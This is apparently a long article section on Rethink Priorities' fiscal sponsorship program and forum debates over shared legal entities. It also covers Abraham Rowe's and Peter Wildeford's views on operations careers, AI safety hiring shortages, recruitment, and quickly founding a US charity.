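Wildeford thought the program could offer its full service only if the projects were legally part of Rethink Priorities. He argued this on the EA Forum, in a discussion of Effective Ventures. That charity then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the career advice group 80,000 Hours and several other prominent EA organizations. A critic had argued that these groups should separate, and another reader, Will Bradshaw, suggested selling them operations services from outside.

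Wildeford replied that a provider could offer almost no useful personnel, legal or financial help unless it was the same legal entity as the project. Projects such as Epoch were therefore "legally the same" as Rethink Priorities and kept their independence through "norms instead of laws." A commenter, Arepo, asked why a provider on a generous retainer couldn't do the same work. Wildeford answered that a group cannot rent another charity's tax status, and that nobody can fully take over a group's books and payroll without being legally responsible for them.

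Another participant disagreed about the books and payroll. Specialist accounting firms already keep charities' accounts and prepare most of their filings, and professional employer organizations can take on legal responsibility for much personnel work. Sharing an entity avoids some fixed costs, such as about $10,000 a year for a law firm to register a charity to raise funds in every US state. But the participant put the total saving in the low tens of thousands of dollars. That matters little to a group with a budget of several million, which could even spend less by being independent.

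A commenter called Jason proposed reversing the arrangement. The small group would keep its own legal entity, board and money, and pay the larger one to supply staff. It could then end the contract and hire the staff itself. Jason admitted that this would be awkward to run. Wildeford thought it would defeat the purpose for founders who wanted to avoid administration, but he agreed that many groups should never seek a sponsor or should eventually leave one.

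Wildeford was right about tax status but overstated the rest. Rowe's consultancy later ran back offices for separate organizations, and Special Projects planned events for the Cooperative AI Foundation without sponsoring it. An independent group can hire contractors for most of its administrative work, but it can't ignore administration completely because its board remains responsible for what they do.

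The other objection concerned risk. Elizabeth (2023), in *EA orgs' legal structure inhibits risk taking and information sharing*, argued that projects in one legal entity share legal liability and bad publicity, so the entity becomes cautious on behalf of them all. Even when everyone would accept a risk, getting their agreement can take more time than the matter is worth. Elizabeth's main example was the leader of an Effective Ventures project who was refused permission to comment publicly on a controversy. When Elizabeth checked the story, the leader was no longer sure that the refusal was wrong or that it would have stood if challenged. A clearer case was Giving What We Can, which had to stop its pledge drive after the FTX collapse because the Effective Ventures board had set a conservative rule and had no time to consider exceptions.

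Elizabeth guessed that sharing an entity was a mistake for several large organizations but still made sense for short projects and as a starting point. Schmidt Ibáñez, a member of the Special Projects team giving a personal view, thought this was "roughly right," depending on how risky the projects were and how the sponsor structured the relationship. Under Model L, for instance, the sponsor owns the project as a separate company, and most liabilities stay with the project. An anonymous commenter objected that more caution might be welcome after FTX.

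Gooen replied that he had seen no such interference at Rethink Priorities. He called the relationship "fairly heavy" because the sponsor took a lot of responsibility for QURI's finances and operations, and he expected it to object or remove QURI if QURI acted questionably. He saw this as a benefit, since it set a minimum standard. Elizabeth answered that Effective Ventures had also approved everything until a crisis, so the lack of interference at Rethink Priorities so far proved little. Rowe did not join the discussion.

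Elizabeth's evidence is all from Effective Ventures and doesn't show Rethink Priorities silencing a project, but Rethink Priorities' projects also faced the exposure she described. It was Epoch's fiscal sponsor in late 2022, when its lawyers were studying possible FTX clawbacks. By the end of 2024, sponsored projects accounted for $6.6 million of its $10.4 million in donor-restricted funds. A serious claim against Rethink Priorities could have disrupted payroll for every project. This risk grows as the projects do, which is another reason for a group to leave once it is large.

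### The program in 2025 and 2026

Davis reported that in 2025 the program had eight sponsored projects, one client that bought services without sponsorship, and four full-time-equivalent staff. It received 40 expressions of interest that year. Newer projects included Truthful AI, the Vista Institute and the Centre for AI Security and Access, which works on sharing AI technology more widely without weakening security.

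Davis described the program as self-financing. Its operations cost $650,000, about 8% of the projects' expected spending of $7.7 million. A 14% charge on that spending would have raised nearly $1.1 million, so older or larger projects may have paid lower rates, or the fees may have covered costs outside the $650,000. The core operations budget also included some support for Special Projects, which makes it hard to tell whether the fees covered all the program's costs.

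By then, Footitt had become Rethink Priorities' permanent COO, the job Rowe left in 2024. That year, the organization paid Rowe's new consultancy $74,232 to help with the handover and to manage animal welfare projects during an employee's parental leave.

The AI governance team that Rowe had wanted Special Projects to support became IAPS in 2023. Davis expected it to separate fully from Rethink Priorities in 2026, and said that preparing for this had put extra demands on operations. Rowe now sits on an IAPS board, which suggests that the separation has happened or is well advanced.

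Epoch and Apollo, the program's two best-known clients, have left. The program planned to hold another call for proposals in 2026 and take on new projects, mainly ones that reduce risks from AI.

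## What Rowe later said operations work was worth, 2024 to 2026

On August 29, 2024, just before the tenth anniversary of his first contact with EA, Rowe posted an estimate of the good he had done in that time. He wrote in *abrahamrowe's Quick takes* that he did not think his operations work, including four years as COO of Rethink Priorities, was "particularly impactful," because operations staff are easier to hire than people for other roles.

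Rowe made a partial exception for the extra help he gave organizations at critical times, when they needed someone they already trusted, and credited himself with "mild benefits" there. He made another for his advising and consulting for animal welfare and AI groups, which he thought was probably his most impactful operations work, though he was unsure whether operations had much impact at all. He felt the effect of his donations far more tangibly, and he counted only about $30,000 of those as doing good that would not otherwise have happened.

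Rowe warned that his reasoning was not very rigorous or transparent. He deliberately took a critical view of his work, and he offered no evidence for many of his claims. He did not assess Special Projects separately. He wrote that he had made a real difference to the launch of two organizations besides those he helped found, but he did not name them, so it is unclear whether Rethink Priorities sponsored them.

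### The argument from replaceability

Rowe's conclusion assumes that a worker's impact is how much more they achieve than the next-best candidate would have in the same job. It also assumes that operations staff are easy to hire, so the next-best candidate would have been nearly as good. If both are true, an operations worker's impact is small. Rowe judged his earlier campaigning at Mercy For Animals the same way because he thought the charity would have found someone else good.

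The first premise is sensible for choosing a career but not for valuing a department. Suppose a research group produces 100 units of useful work a year with its chosen COO, 97 with the runner-up, and 50 with nobody in charge of payroll, hiring and accounts. The COO's counterfactual impact is 3 units, but the operations work is worth 50. Someone deciding whether to apply for the job should care about the 3, while a founder deciding whether to pay for administration should care about the 50. Even the 3 units may be worth having, since 3% of the $11.4 million Rethink Priorities spent in 2023 is about $340,000.

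The second premise is weaker for senior jobs than for junior ones. The roughly 200 applications that Rowe reported in 2021 show that many people wanted to work in operations at Rethink Priorities, but they don't show how many could have run the department. A large pool of qualified people also doesn't guarantee that the best two would perform about equally well. Joseph Lemien, a forum commenter, doubted that a COO could even estimate the gap, because the COO would have to guess how well a stranger would do in a job where performance depends heavily on the organization.

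Lemien also suggested that good operations mostly prevents harm. An organization with bad accounts doesn't know how much money it has or what it owes, and the benefit of excellent accounts is smaller than that harm. If so, a competent COO may look back on four years without a disaster and see little to take credit for.

### Wildeford's case for "doer" careers

Two days after Rowe's post, Wildeford argued nearly the opposite in *Peter Wildeford's Quick takes*. He thought more people in EA should consider careers in operations, management and other "doer" work rather than research, and that the movement should give such work higher status. He believed it often had more impact than research, especially at the margin. He cited his own career, writing that he had been an average or below-average researcher but had probably done much more good as a manager, by bringing in at least a dozen researchers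 who would not otherwise have been in the field.

A reader, Will Aldred, quoted Rowe's reflection and asked how two people who had worked together for years could disagree so much. He thought the answer should affect many people's career choices, and suggested that they each give their ideal ratio of early-career people aiming for operations to those aiming for research. Neither gave a number in the exchange that followed.

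Rowe replied on September 4 that the two views weren't exactly opposite. He said senior roles are generally harder to fill, so a person who is good at one might have more impact by taking it. He also distinguished the impact his own work had turned out to have from the impact a person can expect from an operations career, though he leaned toward a low estimate of both because so many qualified people apply. He agreed with Wildeford that more people should consider "doer" careers over research, but thought even more should earn money to donate. He wondered whether each of them saw only one side of the job market, since Wildeford hired researchers and he hired operations staff.

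Much of the disagreement is about what "operations" covers. Rowe meant back-office work, and he thought founding organizations or running programs could be very impactful. Wildeford had grouped operations with management, and his evidence was about management. A reader named Rebecca suspected that the two would not really disagree if they defined the term the same way. That is mostly right, but a COO does both kinds of work, so their views are hardest to reconcile for a job like Rowe's.

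Another commenter, Chris Leong, supported Rowe's view as it applies to AI safety. He thought fewer people could do useful research there than good operations work, partly because people who prefer other causes will still take an operations job in AI safety.

### The shortage of senior operators in AI safety

Later surveys of employers found something different for senior jobs. For *Survey results* (2025), two 80,000 Hours staff members surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organizations. Great chiefs of staff, who take on some of a chief executive's work, were among the hardest people to find, along with people who had policy experience, spoke Mandarin, or combined European citizenship with knowledge of AI. 80,000 Hours did not say how many respondents named each group.

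*Scaling organisations making AI go well* draws on a survey by its publisher, 80,000 Hours, and another by a grantmaker. In both, organizations had most trouble filling senior management and operations jobs, such as COO, chief of staff and director of operations. Few applicants combine management experience with knowledge of AI safety and good strategic judgment. Employers also find it harder to assess a manager's judgment than a researcher's papers, and the most experienced managers have little time for courses and conferences. Some organizations have responded by promoting junior staff. 80,000 Hours wants people to take these jobs, but it also recommends research careers, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate this shortage more than others.

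*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reconciles much of this with Rowe's experience. The author, who works on building the field, distinguishes "hard" operations, such as finance and law, from "soft" operations, such as managing programs and talent. Organizations can usually hire from outside the field for hard operations, but soft operations usually require people who already know the field. For senior jobs, employers mostly find committed juniors or experienced people with little commitment to the mission. Many generalist openings seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. The author relied partly on unpublished data and anecdotes, including five interviews with senior operations staff.

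Employers may be causing some of the shortage. *AI safety is maturing*, a 2026 study, is based on seven interviews and one written answer, obtained after researchers contacted about 20 organizations. Several participants said that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgment takes years to develop. If they are right, organizations could fill more senior jobs by hiring from other industries and training people, though one reader doubted that anyone could learn so quickly without a lot of individual mentoring. Participants also hired mainly through personal connections, so they miss good outsiders. The leader of one small research organization, which had recently filled a post through a referral, said that hiring for operations was not among its main problems.

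These findings suggest that Rowe was harder to replace than he thought, though they concern AI safety groups in 2025 and 2026 and so don't directly refute what he said about his years at Rethink Priorities. When Rethink Priorities hired him in 2020, he had already run a charity and was committed to EA, the combination that employers now struggle to find. 80,000 Hours describes a top candidate as someone who might have led operations while an organization grew from 30 staff to 100 or more, and by 2024 Rowe had nearly that record.

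### The recruitment essay

Rowe valued one part of operations much more highly in *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful*, which he posted on November 3, 2025. By then he had helped run several dozen hiring rounds for around 15 organizations. Searches for leaders and for recruiters had consistently failed to find strong candidates.

In the essay, cross-posted from Good Structures, Rowe ranked whom to hire as an organization's second most consequential decision, after what to work on. Most of the charities he had in mind do research or advocacy, so their results depend directly on how good their people are. Strategy and culture also depend on hiring, because an organization has to hire its strategists and managers. Recruiters also save time. Rowe typically spends 50 to 60 hours hiring one person who will report to him, and he expects his colleagues together to spend about as much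 again. An organization that makes five such hires a year would therefore spend 500 to 600 hours on them, more than a quarter of a full-time job.

He thought good recruiters were scarce because the job needs three abilities that few people combine:

- **Project management.** A recruiter may have to handle thousands of applications and write individually to hundreds of people.
- **Judgment under uncertainty.** The recruiter has to work out whether the job description, the salary or the advertising is at fault when a search goes badly, and should be able to test and improve the methods of assessment.
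- **Knowledge of the field.** Employers want someone who can tell, for example, what a candidate's years at one animal advocacy group suggest about their views. Rowe was not convinced that employers were wise to rely on such clues.

Most applicants for recruiting jobs stress the first ability. People with all three often leave for management or research, which have higher status. Rowe tentatively proposed giving recruiters more recognition.

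### Why hiring is hard to study

An employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done in the job. It can compare scores with performance only among the people it hired, who all did well in the hiring round. Doing well in a hiring round is also a different skill from doing the job. Rowe saw no cheap way to run a proper randomized trial.

Psychologists have still tried to measure which methods work, but Rowe reported that even the best correlate only moderately with later performance. For years psychologists regarded tests of general mental ability as strong predictors, until researchers argued in 2021 that a major study behind that belief relied on dubious statistical choices. Rowe took no side, but thought the dispute showed how little psychologists had settled.

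Suppose scores correlate at 0.4 with performance, and the winner of a hiring round scores one standard deviation above the runner-up. On average, the winner would perform only 0.4 standard deviations better. If performance follows a bell curve, the runner-up would be the better worker about 38% of the time. Rowe believes that talent is instead "extremely right-tailed," with a few people far better than everyone else. In that case, a moderate correlation helps an employer avoid bad hires but does little to help find the best candidate.

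This partly supports the 2024 argument. If hiring methods are weak, the person hired for an operations job won't, on average, be much better than the runner-up. But the actual gap between two candidates may be large in either direction, which undermines the inference that applicants differ little because the pool is deep. The possibility of a large gap also makes better selection, which is the recruiter's job, valuable.

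Rowe gave two reasons why he might be wrong about recruitment. The first was that the groups he works with already hire well by nonprofit standards, so a better recruiter might add little. He doubted this because he had rarely seen them analyze what a job required, follow up on rejected candidates, or check whether their past assessments had predicted performance. The second, which he found more convincing, was that large companies have strong incentives to solve these problems and seem to struggle too, so perhaps only marginal improvements are possible. He thought he might find the essay misguided in ten years.

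A commenter from an animal charity said that such charities can't afford to track rejected candidates and are too small to learn much from their own experiments, and suggested that one central body could collect the data for many of them. Rowe had a commercial interest in the subject, because Good Structures specialized in recruiting for operations jobs.

### An exception or a change of mind

Rowe does not mention the 2024 reflection in the essay, but in both he judges how much difference a person makes by how hard such people are to find. He thought an individual made little difference in operations generally, because staff were easy to find, but that a skilled recruiter made a "fairly large" difference, because recruiters were not. He therefore seems to have made an exception for recruiting rather than abandoned his earlier view.

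This is a large exemption for a former COO, however, because hiring was a major part of operations at Rethink Priorities as it grew, and leadership jobs are the other kind he found hard to fill. In the 2024 reflection, Rowe described serving on a hiring committee that recruited a researcher who, he believed, would not otherwise have worked on EA issues, and who had 10 to 20 times the impact of the average researcher in EA animal welfare. He listed this under research. If he had counted it as operations, his estimate of the value of operations work would have been much higher, although he would have had to share the credit with the rest of the committee.

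### Starting a charity without a sponsor

Ten days after the recruitment essay, Rowe posted his guide to starting a 501(c)(3) quickly. Good Structures' 40-day version of the process is divided into small tasks, many of which a founder can do at the same time.

| Task | Rowe's estimate |
|---|---|
| Incorporate in Delaware | 2 days |
| Get a mailing address | 1 day |
| Get a federal tax number online | 5 minutes |
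| Fill in the IRS application, apart from the description of activities | 20 minutes |
| Receive expedited approval | 30 days at best |
| Open a bank account | 2 days for an American |
| Set up payroll | 2 weeks |
| Set up accounting | 1 day |
| Arrange health insurance | About 30 days |
| Arrange a retirement plan | About 45 days |

The table leaves out the slowest step, finding a donor whose deadline justifies the expedited request. Rowe puts the time for this at infinity. He has seen expedited requests succeed when the gift was between 10% and 50% of the first year's budget. The process takes about two weeks longer for founders without a US social security number, because they can't get the tax number online.

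Some of Rowe's most useful advice is about the IRS. As he understands it, an application marked for expediting still joins the ordinary months-long queue. He recommends also faxing the request, for about $1.50, so that someone notices it and assigns the application to a reviewer, then phoning a week or two later. He says lawyers are very unlikely to do this unless asked. He had seen several dozen expedited applications, and a founder needs only an afternoon to use what he learned from them, which fits his view that advising was his most valuable operations work.

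His estimate of eight to ten months for an ordinary application may be too high. Elsewhere in the guide, he says review typically takes six to eight months, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that the IRS decides 80% of applications within 191 days, or a little over six months.

For most founders, the wait for the IRS's decision matters less than it seems. Incorporation, an address, a bank account and payroll take about 19 days if done in sequence. A group whose funder will pay before the IRS decides could employ people in about three weeks, far less than the year that Wildeford thought sponsorship had saved Epoch. The filing fee is also tiny compared with a sponsor's annual charge, though a founder who follows Rowe's advice will have to pay outside payroll and bookkeeping firms.

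Sponsorship is safer than an expedited application when the donor's deadline is real. Every expedited application Rowe has seen was faster than an ordinary one, but that is little help if the gift expires first. If a donor has promised $250,000 toward a first-year budget of $500,000, a founder who relies on expediting is risking half the budget on Rowe's 60% success rate. A sponsor that had already agreed to take the project could accept the money immediately, if the donor was willing to give that way. But the founder would then find it harder to argue to the IRS that the gift depended on a quick decision.
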